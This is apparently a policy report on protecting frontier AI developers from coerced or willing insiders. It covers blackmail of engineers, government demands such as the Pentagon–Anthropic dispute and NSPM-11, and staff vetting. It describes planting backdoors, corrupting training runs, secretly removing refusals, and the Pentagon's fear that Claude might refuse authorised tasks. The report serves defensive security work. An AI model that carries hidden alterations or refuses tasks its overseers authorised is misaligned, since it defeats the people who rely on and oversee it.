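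Two days after the fire, police arrested two people over a possible gunshot near Altman's home. Fox News' *Two arrested possible shooting near OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home* reports that OpenAI said the incident had nothing to do with him, so it doesn't belong in a count of attacks on AI executives.

Ordinary employees have also encountered threats. In *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives*, a Wall Street Journal investigation, Ellis, Elinson and Li (2026) describe a man who followed an employee through the doors of Anthropic's offices on 15 April. He told a guard that a senior executive was "going to be killed" and that he needed to warn someone. The encounter ended without violence or an arrest. That month, a man who had applied to Anthropic under a false name allegedly posted a threat to skin employees' children.

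AI companies are spending millions of dollars to protect their executives, according to Il Post's *Le minacce contro le aziende di AI sono in aumento* (2026). This spending makes sense when the threat is someone with a list of chief executives' addresses. It does less for an evaluation engineer, who is less famous but may be more useful to a saboteur. She may need help removing her address from public websites, and someone to call if a stranger turns up at her child's school.

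An angry individual usually threatens openly, often addresses the whole company and may want it to close. An intelligence service that wants to sabotage a model has reason to threaten one person in private, show that it knows about their work or family, and ask for something small. The two can be hard to tell apart, because a state can hire a local criminal to intimidate people, as investigators allege in the Palantir case. Employees therefore shouldn't have to decide which kind of threat they have received. They can report either kind to the same person, who decides whether to call a guard, a counter-intelligence officer or both.

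### What the reporting procedure should promise

The person outside the management chain who receives contact reports can also receive reports of threats, unless their own project would suffer if training stopped. They should explain at the start who else will have to know, because the company may have to break a promise of complete secrecy, for instance if somebody's life is in danger.

The company should write down what it will not punish. A short version might read: "If someone threatens you, tell us before you do what they ask. We will not discipline you for the threat, for having kept quiet until now, or for a private matter they threaten to reveal. If the matter breaks our rules, we will treat your report as a strong reason for leniency. We cannot promise that the police will do the same." The last two sentences are less comforting, but they make the rule easier to believe.

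Employees also judge such promises by what happened to earlier warnings. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, OpenAI staff complained to leaders and the board about weak security for years, and some concluded that management cared more about keeping up with competitors. OpenAI says it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show its security programme working. An employee who believes nobody acted on those complaints has less reason to risk reporting blackmail, which is much more personal than a complaint about weak security.

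A threatened employee needs a lawyer of their own. The company's lawyers represent the company, whose interests may differ from the employee's once there is a question of blame. The company can pay for an outside lawyer without learning what the employee tells that lawyer. Depending on the threat, it may also need to pay for a hotel, an immigration lawyer or a counsellor for the employee's family.

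The employee should temporarily lose the access the blackmailer wants. This protects the model and lets the employee say truthfully that they can't do what the blackmailer asks. But if only one person loses access on the day of a threat, colleagues will notice and the blackmailer may find out. The company can make the change look routine by altering several people's permissions at once or moving the employee to another project. It should keep the employee's pay and job title the same, and set a date for reviewing the decision.

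Dismissing someone may be worse than keeping them in a harmless job. In 1983 the CIA dismissed Edward Lee Howard, whom it had been preparing for a post in Moscow, after lie-detector tests pointed to drug use and petty theft. American officials concluded that he later gave the Soviets what he had learned. He fled the United States in 1985 and was never tried. The CIA had good reason not to send him to Moscow, but dismissing him gave him a grievance while he still knew its secrets.

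The company should call the police at once if anyone is in immediate danger. Before reporting other threats, it should discuss the timing with the employee and their lawyer, because a visible police visit could provoke the blackmailer. If a foreign state may be involved, an American company can contact the FBI, preferably an agent its security team already knows. Whoever calls should pass on the original messages, not just a summary.

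Anthropic's report of a threat in 2025 shows why it helps to give police the original messages. According to Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows*, the company told police that a user had told Claude he had bought a rifle and had Anthropic's chief executive "in his sights". It did not give them the transcripts, so they could not judge how serious he was. The user said he had been joking, and police did not arrest or charge him. The article is hostile to Anthropic. Still, a company that receives such a message can be blamed for staying silent or for overreacting, and giving police the original words reduces both risks.

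### Whether to offer amnesty after harm

A company can fairly easily promise leniency to an employee who has refused a blackmailer, but it is harder to promise it to one who has already damaged a model. The company most needs to hear from the employee who did the damage, because they may be the only person who knows which setting they changed. Every day they stay silent, the company may spend more money training the faulty model or sell it to more customers.

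Aviation offers some evidence that leniency leads people to report. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA. If they do so within ten days, the aviation regulator will generally waive the penalty for an unintentional violation. The system has collected more than two million reports. But the protection excludes crimes and deliberate violations, so it is a better model for an engineer who was deceived than for one who knowingly corrupted a training run.

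Competition law goes further and can protect even companies that broke the law on purpose. The US Justice Department can spare the first company that confesses to a price-fixing cartel from criminal prosecution. After the department made this offer more generous and predictable in 1993, applications rose from about one a year to more than one a month. But these companies were also racing to confess before their partners did, a pressure that a lone employee with a blackmailer doesn't feel.

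There are serious objections to amnesty. A willing saboteur who fears discovery could invent a blackmailer. Colleagues who resisted a threat may resent someone who gave in and kept the same job. Staff may also take the first demand less seriously if they think they can obey it and confess later. An employer's promise not to dismiss or sue someone doesn't prevent a prosecutor from charging them.

A limited promise answers most of these objections. The company can guarantee that it will not dismiss or sue an employee who acted under a real threat, if they report the damage within a fixed time, such as seven days, and before anyone else finds it. They must also describe everything they changed and help to repair it. A later confession should still count strongly in their favour, but the company does not guarantee the outcome. Somebody who invented the threat gets no protection. The company can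 still restrict the access of an employee who keeps their job, and one who has corrupted a training run may never work on one again.

Someone who misses the deadline by a day has less reason to confess, so leniency should shrink gradually instead of ending on the eighth day. Investigators should also rarely expect clear proof from coerced people, since a careful blackmailer may have made the threat by phone or in person.

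### The engineer with parents abroad

The engineer whose parents live abroad could have told her employer about the threat at any of three points, or not at all. Suppose her training run lasts 60 days and costs $500,000 a day.

If she reports the man's message the day it arrives, she has not yet tampered with anything. The security contact asks her to keep the message, finds her a lawyer and moves her to other work along with two colleagues, so that the change looks like a reorganisation. Another engineer checks the settings before the run begins. The company loses perhaps a few days of work. Her parents may still be in danger, and nobody should tell her otherwise, but obeying would not have made them safe either, because the man could have repeated the threat the following month.

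If she changes the setting and confesses five days into the run, the team stops it, corrects the setting and starts again. The company has wasted about $2.5 million, and she is still within the seven days. If she waits until day 20, the company has wasted $10 million and she no longer has a guarantee. Her confession would still save the company the remaining $20 million, which is a good argument for treating her leniently.

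If she never says anything, the company spends the full $30 million on a damaged model, and her colleagues will blame the poor result on the wrong causes and may make unnecessary changes to the next one. The man now knows that she will obey, and he can threaten to expose her sabotage, which is a worse threat than trouble for her parents.

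## Handle pressure from governments

Unlike a blackmailer, a government may have legal power over an AI developer. It can cancel the company's contracts, stop an employee's relatives from travelling or order the company to change a model. Some government demands are lawful and deserve a proper answer, while others are attempts to corrupt the company's work. Staff need to know how to tell them apart and who should reply.

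### Orders, phone calls and secret meetings

Suppose a government wants a developer's model to help with a task the model now refuses. A ministry could send the company a public legal order, which the company could obey or challenge in court. A minister could phone the chief executive and mention, without citing any law, that a large contract is due for renewal. Or an intelligence officer could ask a training engineer to remove the refusal without telling anyone.

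The finished model might be the same in all three cases. The company, its customers and the courts can find out what changed after a public order, but after the phone call, perhaps only the chief executive knows the real reason. An engineer who does what the intelligence officer asks has sabotaged the model, even if she believes she is serving her country.

A government may also try a different approach if its first one fails. A minister who can't persuade the company by phone may issue an order, and an official turned away by the company's lawyers may look for a more helpful employee.

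### Why the same change can be regulation or corruption

Chinese rules in force since August 2023 require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", so a developer in Beijing that trains its model to avoid discussing the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings is complying with regulation. If an engineer in San Francisco secretly trained an American model to do the same at the Chinese government's request, her employer would say the model had a hidden loyalty.

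Americans disagree in a similar way about their own government. In July 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Supporters thought this would remove political bias, while critics thought it would let the government decide which opinions a model's answers may contain.

People disagree about what a sound model would say, so examining the change itself will not settle such arguments. They can more easily agree on how a legitimate change should be made.

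| Test | Question to ask | Reason for concern |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Which law allows this demand, and does it cover this change? | The official mentions national security but no law |
| Disclosure | Who is allowed to know? | The employee must hide the demand from their employer |
| Right of appeal | Which court or independent body could cancel it? | None could, or the punishment comes before any hearing |
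| Who carries it out | Will the usual staff make and review the change? | One employee must make it alone |

Lawyers have to answer the questions about legal basis and appeal, but an employee can usually answer the other two herself. If an official wants her to act alone and keep the request from her employer, she should refuse and report it, whichever government he works for.

The tests measure whether a company can examine and contest a demand, not whether the demand is wise. A dictatorship can easily pass a law, so a clear legal basis for a demand offers little reassurance where no court would dare to overrule the government.

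### Saudi Arabia and the Twitter employees

A state can recruit a company's employee instead of making an official demand, as Saudi Arabia did at Twitter. Twitter hired Ahmad Abouammo, an American citizen, as a media partnerships manager in 2013, according to Ballotpedia's *Abouammo v. United States*. His work with prominent users in the Middle East gave him an ordinary reason to meet an aide to Mohammed bin Salman, now the Saudi crown prince. Prosecutors said the aide gave him a luxury watch in London in 2014, and that he then looked up the email address and phone number behind an anonymous account that criticised the royal family.

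Dorsey & Whitney's *June 11 Supreme Court Update* puts the alleged payment for information about Saudi dissidents at $300,000. When FBI agents questioned Abouammo at his home in Seattle, he allegedly created a false invoice to explain some of the money. His lawyers argued that he had been paid for legitimate work.

A jury convicted him in 2022 of acting as a Saudi agent and of other crimes, and a judge sentenced him to 42 months in prison. An appeals court upheld the conviction in 2024 but ordered the judge to reconsider the sentence, according to Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court to Hear Ex-Twitter Employee's Saudi Spying Case* (2025). In June 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned his conviction for obstructing the investigation. Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Sides With Convicted Saudi Spy in Venue Fight* (2026) explains that prosecutors should have brought that charge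 in Seattle, where he made the invoice, not in California. The ruling did not concern his conviction as a foreign agent.

Prosecutors also charged a Twitter engineer, Ali Alzabarah, with looking up data on more than 6,000 accounts for Saudi Arabia in 2015. He left for Saudi Arabia before they could arrest him, so no court has tested the allegation. Saudi police had also sent Twitter official emergency requests about at least 33 of the accounts. Twitter could question or refuse those requests, but an employee with the right access could supply the data without the company knowing.

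The Saudis wanted information, not sabotage, but a state could approach an AI engineer in the same way, starting with a business meeting that the engineer's employer arranged.

### What China can demand of its citizens

Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law, passed in 2017, requires all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn about it. Other articles let intelligence agencies ask people for help and allow up to 15 days' detention for obstructing their work.

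American officials often describe Article 7 as a duty to spy on demand. The Chinese government replies that the same law requires intelligence agencies to act lawfully and respect people's rights. In 2018 the telecoms company Huawei submitted an opinion from a Chinese law firm, Zhong Lun, arguing that Chinese law did not oblige equipment makers to plant backdoors. Donald Clarke, an American specialist in Chinese law, objected that the written law is a poor guide to whether a company could actually refuse. Jeremy Daum of Yale thinks critics exaggerate what Article 7 requires, but he also thinks its wording matters little because the Chinese state can pressure people without it.

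Clarke and Daum's practical point is convincing. If the security police visit an engineer's parents, the engineer will not get to argue in court about what Article 7 means. But the law is not evidence of how often officials make such demands, or of how a particular Chinese employee would respond.

Officials may use relatives to pressure someone abroad. In 2017 people working for the Chinese government flew an elderly man from China to New Jersey to persuade his son to return. Beijing accused the son, a former official, of corruption. Others later left a note at the son's house, promising that his wife and children would be all right if he went back and spent ten years in prison.

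A New York jury convicted three men over the campaign in 2023. President Trump later pardoned one of them, a former police sergeant who said he had not known he was working for China. The aim was to bring a man home, but someone could use the same threat to make an employee alter a training run. Iran and Saudi Arabia have also pressured exiles through their families, so a developer should offer help to any employee who receives such a threat, not just those from China.

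### Travel limits, and China's fear of recruitment

In March 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI researchers and founders to avoid visiting the United States. Officials feared that travellers might reveal secrets, or that the US government might detain an executive as a bargaining chip. They had in mind the case of Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's finance chief, whom Canada arrested in 2018 at the request of the United States. American prosecutors said she had misled a bank, while the Chinese government called the case political. She returned to China in 2021.

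China tightened the limits in 2026. *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (The Business Times, 2026), a Bloomberg story based on unnamed sources, reports that leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek have faced foreign travel restrictions since earlier that year. The spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives now also need Beijing's approval for even short trips abroad, though how many families this affects is unclear. China has long imposed similar limits on nuclear scientists and the heads of state-owned companies.

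Separate rules on exit bans took effect on 15 September. They cover cases from criminal investigations to possible breaches of China's industrial and technological security. Officials can use them against engineers and specialists as well as founders (Prior, 2026, *China's New Exit Controls On Tech Talent And Capital Rattle Global Firms*).

China has also publicly accused the United States of recruiting its experts. In August 2023 its Ministry of State Security said that a CIA officer had befriended a defence-industry employee surnamed Zeng while he was studying in Italy. The officer supposedly took him to dinners and the opera, and later offered him money and help moving his family to America. Nobody outside China can check this account, but the fear behind it is reasonable, since in 2025 the CIA published Chinese-language videos inviting Chinese officials to contact it.

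Travel limits keep researchers away from foreign recruiters but also make them more dependent on their own government. For example, a founder whose daughter needs permission to study abroad has a strong reason not to displease the officials who grant it.

Developers outside China need a plan for staff who visit relatives there, since an exit ban could prevent them from returning. The company can offer legal advice before the trip, ask the employee to leave work devices at home, and suspend their remote access to the training systems until they return. The same precautions make sense for visits to any country that might detain or pressure the employee.

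### The Pentagon's demand to Anthropic

The best-documented case of government pressure on a frontier developer involves the Pentagon and Anthropic. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, describes how it began. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

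Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's leaders on 24 February 2026 and gave them three days to accept. If they refused, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems, and cut it off from the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin observes that using the Act would have treated the company as essential to national security, which is hard to reconcile with calling it a danger.

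Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, though some agencies had six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and told military contractors to end all business with Anthropic, including non-military business. The Pentagon issued formal notices in early March under two laws.

The government mainly argued that elected leaders and military commanders should decide how to use a lawful tool, and that Anthropic wanted a veto. Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He later said that the company's leaders had wanted officials to call for permission in real time if they needed an exception, and that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. According to WFMD, the Pentagon's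 spokesman said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement.

Anthropic replied that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. It offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. It also gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it could not see, alter or switch off a model after delivery, and had no technical way to enforce its usage limits on the Pentagon. It told the Pentagon that it did not object to Claude's use in the operation Michael mentioned.

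Even if all this is right, a supplier could still tamper with a new version before delivering it. The government conceded in court that this risk was no greater with Claude than with any other model whose workings nobody fully understands. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic.

### What the courts decided

The two laws led to different results. Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a hearing beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the definition of a supply-chain risk under the law before her. The evidence included an email Michael sent Anthropic the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, saying they were "very close" to agreeing a contract.

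A federal appeals court in Washington, which considered the designation under the other law, refused in April to suspend it while the case continued. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court as reasoning that the financial harm to one company mattered less than the danger of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war.

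On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority thought the Pentagon had reasonably feared that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered authorised. The judges held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", though they did not doubt its good intentions. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover a contractor's honest and open enforcement of its restrictions, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

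The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and can forbid contractors to use it in Pentagon work. The ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to reconsider, because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

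The majority's disregard for motive makes some sense for buying weapons, because software that refuses an officer's order causes the same problem even if its maker meant well. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports the company's objection that the majority's reading could apply to every government contractor. That reading would also be a poor definition of sabotage for an AI developer, because it would put an engineer who adds an agreed and documented refusal in the same category as one who hides a backdoor.

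The four tests clearly distinguish the designation from a secret approach to an employee. The government announced it publicly and addressed it to the company, and Anthropic could go to court, though only after the penalties had begun. The designation's legal basis failed under one law but has so far survived under the other.

Open disputes of this kind can still tempt insiders to act on their own. An engineer who agreed with the Pentagon might have secretly removed one of Claude's refusals, or one who disagreed might have weakened the version the military used. Both acts would have been sabotage, however the courts later ruled on the designation.

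### What NSPM-11 changed

On 5 June 2026, while the lawsuits were under way, President Trump signed a memorandum on the use of AI by national security agencies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires agencies to ensure, through contract terms or other means, that no company or adversary can prevent the use of an AI system the military depends on, disable or degrade it, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval.

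It also tells them to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have repeatedly acted against these policies. Agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year for urgent needs and must report each one to the White House within 30 days. Breaking Defense notes that the National Security Agency was already using Anthropic's Mythos, and that an exception could let that use continue.

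A rule against unapproved changes could help prevent insider sabotage. If an agency keeps a record of the exact model it approved, a coerced engineer cannot quietly replace that model with an altered one. But the agency would have to approve urgent repairs too, so the contract should specify who can approve repairs at night or during a crisis. The rule would not protect against a backdoor that was already in the model when the agency approved it.

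NSPM-11 also gave agencies 120 days, until early October 2026, to develop partnerships with willing AI companies. These may include sharing intelligence about threats, joint security exercises, stronger protection for data centres and help with vetting staff. A developer that suspects a foreign intelligence service is approaching its engineers could benefit greatly from this help. It should find out what personal information the government would keep, because an agency that helps protect employees might later be in a dispute with their employer.

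In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, a former official at the National Security Agency, writes that the memorandum does not settle who may decide the limits on military AI, and he thinks Congress should decide them. His co-author Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, supports the memorandum's emphasis on human responsibility but doubts that everyone will trust this White House to apply it.

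The memorandum forbids agencies to use AI for unlawful surveillance or to embed ideological bias. EPIC, an American privacy group, objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum gives agencies little guidance on how to protect the rights involved. The Biden-era policy it replaced came with a framework that banned certain uses.

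### One channel for every demand

An AI developer should send every government demand, from any country, to one legal office. Someone there should be available at all hours, so that an official cannot claim the matter was too urgent to wait. Everyone else can answer, "I can't act on this. Please send it to our legal office." The office should then call the agency on a number it has looked up itself, because the official may be an impostor, like the hackers who invited AI experts to join a government committee that did not exist.

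The employee should write down the official's name, agency and exact request, and report them the same day. If the official says the law forbids telling the employer, the employee should speak to an independent lawyer before doing anything. This rule covers changing models and granting access. It must not stop staff from reporting a crime, speaking to a regulator or giving evidence in court.

The legal office should record the demand, the law behind it, who decided how to respond, and every change made to the model as a result. It should also keep a copy of the earlier model so that the company can reverse the change if a court later cancels the order. If a demand comes by phone, the office can send the official a written summary and ask for written confirmation, which will lead some officials to drop the request.

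Chief executives need the same rule, since officials are more likely to call them than to call an engineer. They should report formal orders and informal requests, such as a hint over dinner that a contract might depend on a friendlier model. If a demand would alter a model's behaviour, the legal office should tell the board, including directors who don't work for the company, before the change takes effect.

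Where the law allows, the company should publish the demand and its response. If it cannot publish the details, it may be able to publish a count. American companies, for instance, can report within broad ranges how many national security letters (secret demands for customer records) they receive. Publication won't reveal a secret approach to an employee, but a government will find it harder to influence a model through the company without the public knowing.

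### Secret orders and willing executives

This procedure does not work against a lawful secret order. In early 2025 The Washington Post reported that the British government had secretly ordered Apple to provide access to customers' encrypted cloud data. British law prevented Apple from confirming that the order existed. Apple withdrew its strongest encryption from British customers and appealed. In April 2025 a tribunal refused to keep the basic facts of the case secret.

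Apple had lawyers, money and a tribunal to hear its appeal. A developer in a country without independent courts might have none of these, or might have to close if it refused. Even there, a company with a single channel for government orders can limit how many people know about the order, keep a private record of the change and protect an engineer from having to decide alone. But it still cannot tell customers anything the law forbids it to disclose.

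The procedure is also weak against leaders who want to comply. A chief executive who agrees with an official can tell the legal office to approve a request that has no basis in law, or order the change as a business decision. Staff who suspect this can ask for the reason in writing, refuse to carry out the change, or go to an outside director or a regulator. If the directors support the chief executive and the regulator works for the government that wants the change, staff may have to choose between resigning and going public, with little legal protection.

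## Vet staff and decide what nationality should count for

Vetting can keep an impostor out of a company and show which employees an outsider might be able to pressure. Thorough checks are slow and intrusive, so a developer should save them for people whose roles would let them do the most harm to a model. People disagree most about how much citizenship should count, since it is easy to check but is shared by millions of people who may have nothing else in common.

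### Six checks, in order

Identity comes first, because if the name is false, every later check describes somebody else.

| Check | What a private employer can do | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Examine original documents in person and compare the face with the person interviewed | Genuine documents obtained by fraud |
| Work history | Phone former employers and universities on numbers found independently | A real career with a second, hidden employer |
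| Conflicts of interest | Ask about other jobs, investments and close relationships at competitors, suppliers and customers | A confident lie |
| Finances | For sensitive roles, ask about serious debts and, where lawful, order a credit report | Private loans and debts abroad |
| Foreign ties | For sensitive roles, ask about foreign officials, business interests and relatives whom a government could threaten | Ties the person hides or doesn't know about |
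| Repeated checks | Ask again every year and whenever someone moves to a more sensitive role | A threat made the following week |

American arms-export rules offer a model for the questions about foreign ties. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* explains that some companies must screen staff for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel there, continuing contact with the country's agents or nationals, and business ties. An AI developer can ask staff born in the United States the same questions, since they may have such contacts too.

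### What the law allows, and what only a government can see

American law restricts these checks. An employer needs an applicant's written permission to buy a background report, and must show them the report before rejecting them because of it. Employers generally may not ask about health before making a job offer, and a 1988 law bars most private employers from using lie detectors. California, where most frontier developers have their headquarters, allows credit checks only for certain jobs, including some with access to trade secrets. A company with foreign offices also needs advice on the law in those countries.

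California also lets applicants request a copy of any report an outside investigator writes about them. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the US Senate that this can stop companies from checking for foreign influence, because applicants should not see a counter-intelligence assessment. He has a point, since a spy would learn what the investigator knows. But an honest applicant may need the copy to discover that the investigator has confused her with someone with the same name.

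Only a government can check an applicant against secret intelligence files, and it has better access than a company to tax, border and police records. Lying on its security questionnaire is also a crime, while someone who lies to a private employer often risks only the job. The vetting help that NSPM-11 offers could therefore be valuable. Just Security suggests that the government keep the sensitive evidence and send the company only a recommendation. Because the company could not judge that evidence itself, it should ask for an appeal process for employees.

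### North Korean applicants with false identities

Identity checks are especially useful against North Korean IT workers, who apply for remote jobs under false names and send much of their pay to their government. The applicant usually borrows or steals an American's identity and attends interviews by video. An accomplice in the United States receives the company's laptop and keeps it running at home, so the worker appears to log in from there.

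Christina Chapman kept dozens of these laptops at her home in Arizona. Prosecutors said the scheme used 68 stolen identities, placed workers at 309 American companies and brought in more than $17 million. A judge sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison in July 2025. That November the Justice Department announced five guilty pleas in similar schemes, which had affected more than 136 companies. Amazon's security chief said in December 2025 that the company had stopped more than 1,800 suspected North Korean applicants since April 2024. That figure includes only applicants Amazon suspected, so it doesn't show how many were hired there or at other companies.

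An ordinary background check can miss a stolen identity. KnowBe4, an American company that teaches people to recognise phishing, hired a North Korean in 2024 after four video interviews. The check was clean because the stolen identity belonged to a real American, and the applicant had altered a stock photograph to match. KnowBe4 noticed only when the new employee's laptop began loading malware.

Most of these workers seem to want wages, although some have stolen data and demanded money for it. In one American case, prosecutors said an overseas conspirator had gained access to export-controlled files at a California defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. An impostor who can edit training code could do far more damage if his government asked him to.

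A developer can defeat most of these schemes by meeting each new employee in person, checking their documents and handing them the laptop. It should do this for everyone, because these applicants often claim to be American and a check aimed only at foreigners would miss them. American law also forbids employers from demanding extra work-permit documents from people because they seem foreign.

### How SEAD 4 treats an honest person with a weakness

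An applicant who is honest about her identity may still have a weakness that an outsider could exploit. The US government uses the Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), known as SEAD 4, to decide whether to trust people with classified information or sensitive government positions. The 13 guidelines cover subjects such as foreign influence, debt, alcohol, drugs and criminal conduct.

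Officials are supposed to judge the whole person. They consider how serious and recent the conduct was, how old the person was at the time, whether it is likely to happen again and whether somebody could use it to coerce them. If the person already has access, they also consider whether the person reported the problem voluntarily, answered questions truthfully and sought help. Deliberately giving false information is a serious concern in itself.

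Suppose two engineers each owe $60,000. One fell into debt after a divorce, told his employer and is repaying the money under an agreed plan. The other owes it to a casino, hides it from her husband and left it off her vetting form. The first has a good chance of keeping his access under SEAD 4. The second's chances are much worse, because a blackmailer could threaten to tell her husband and her employer.

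A private developer can copy this preference for openness, but it should not copy SEAD 4's rule that officials resolve any doubt in favour of national security. That rule would lead a company to reject many good applicants over minor doubts and teach the rest to hide their problems. The company can often limit access instead, for example by letting someone with unexplained foreign income work on the public website until it understands where the money comes from. Some of the 13 subjects, such as psychological conditions, also raise legal problems for an ordinary employer.

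### Continuous vetting

Governments traditionally repeated a full investigation every few years. Under continuous vetting, computers regularly search for new records about a person, such as an arrest or bankruptcy, and alert an official. *DCSA Revises Continuous Vetting Requirements for Defense Contractors* (Smith, 2026) reports that DCSA has ended periodic reinvestigations for contractors' staff enrolled in this system. These staff must instead update their security questionnaire every five years.

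Continuous vetting can reveal within days an arrest that might once have gone unnoticed for years, but it can't detect a threat made in a private message, and an alert is useful only if somebody deals with it. In September 2026 contractors were pressing DCSA for figures on how it resolves alerts (Jamison 2026, *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting*). The same month an inspector general found that dozens of federal immigration employees had stayed in sensitive positions despite security concerns (Newhouse 2026, *Dozens of federal immigration employees stayed in sensitive positions despite security concerns*). Their department called it "simply incorrect" to suggest that they had spent years in national security positions without appropriate vetting.

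Government vetting is also slow. According to EIN Presswire's *Hearing Wrap Up*, a congressional auditor testified that more than four million people hold American security clearances and that a top-secret clearance takes over 200 days, 80% longer than the government's goal. An AI developer that had to wait this long for each engineer would need somewhere safe for new staff to work in the meantime.

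### The five tiers of the SL5 standard

The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed proposal for private vetting at AI developers. It aims at SL5, the highest of RAND's five security levels, which is meant to withstand the most capable states. The draft assigns every job to one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, according to the job's access to protected models and critical systems. A separate framework sets the exact boundaries between levels.

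| Tier | What it permits | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Ordinary company systems, with somewhat more access at SenL-2 | A confidentiality agreement, periodic criminal checks and account audits |
| SenL-3 | More sensitive systems | Reports of foreign contacts and limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Highly sensitive systems, but the most protected areas only with an escort | Interviews with the employee and their referees, notice of travel, agreement to two-person approval |
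| SenL-5 | Custody of model weights; the most protected areas without an escort, but never alone | Interviews, intensive monitoring, special rules for custodians and restrictions after leaving |

Staff at every level would also fill in a "Private SF-86", modelled on the long form for government clearances. Hackers stole millions of people's background-check records from the American government, so it seems unwise for a developer to collect such forms from staff who have no access to its models. The developer could use a short form for the lowest levels.

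The company would recheck SenL-1 staff every 18 months and SenL-5 staff every 13. The difference is small, so the higher tiers get most of their extra protection from interviews, monitoring and limits on what one person can do. A developer worried about sabotage should make sure the tiers cover people who can change training data or tests, even if they never handle the weights.

Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether private vetting can be good enough for SL5 without government help, or how to screen foreign citizens and staff in foreign offices to an equivalent standard. They are also unsure how much monitoring would be feasible in states with strict privacy laws, such as California and Illinois.

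### The case for restricting foreign nationals

Supporters of restrictions can point out that some states threaten people's relatives, which may force even a loyal engineer to give way. If the state making the threats controls the records of her past, her employer has little chance of checking it independently. Supporters argue that because one corrupted training run could do enormous damage, it is reasonable to exclude a few people from the most sensitive jobs, even though most of them would never do anything wrong.

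Past cases give this argument some support. Herbig's 2008 study of American spies found that those who began spying after 1990 were more likely than earlier spies to be naturalised citizens with foreign ties. The Google employee who took confidential files about the company's data centres was a Chinese citizen. The American government also normally limits security clearances to citizens.

Export law already makes nationality matter for some work. If a company shows controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States, the law generally treats this as an export to that person's country. According to Just Security, licence exceptions cover some controlled technology for citizens of partner countries, but no comparable exception covers Chinese citizens. The government's policy is to refuse licences for sharing military technical data with them. A Chinese researcher may therefore have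 to stay out of tests designed to produce weapons information, however trustworthy she is.

These are good reasons to restrict particular people from particular tasks, but weaker reasons to exclude every foreigner, since some governments, such as Canada's, are unlikely to threaten a researcher's parents back home.

### The case against

American AI companies depend heavily on researchers from abroad. According to Just Security, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, estimated that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were born or educated abroad. Some of them are American citizens, so a ban on foreigners would remove fewer than 70%, but those it removed might be hard to replace. The New York Times reported that all 11 researchers Meta named when it set up its superintelligence laboratory in 2025 were immigrants,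 and seven were born in China.

Chinese developers are recruiting too, and a researcher whom an American developer turns away may join one. The ban would then give China an expert who knows how American models work.

Discrimination law is another obstacle. Federal law generally forbids employers to reject people because of their national origin, and a separate law protects citizens, refugees, people with asylum and many permanent residents from discrimination over citizenship. Employers can require citizenship where a law or government contract requires it. People on temporary work visas have less protection against citizenship rules, but an employer cannot use such a rule as a pretext for rejecting people of Chinese origin.

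Citizens spy too. Aldrich Ames of the CIA and Robert Hanssen of the FBI, two of Moscow's most damaging American spies, were born in the United States and had passed government vetting. The naturalised spies Herbig studied were also citizens, so a citizenship rule would not have kept them out. Her findings support asking about foreign ties more strongly than they support checking citizenship.

### The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic

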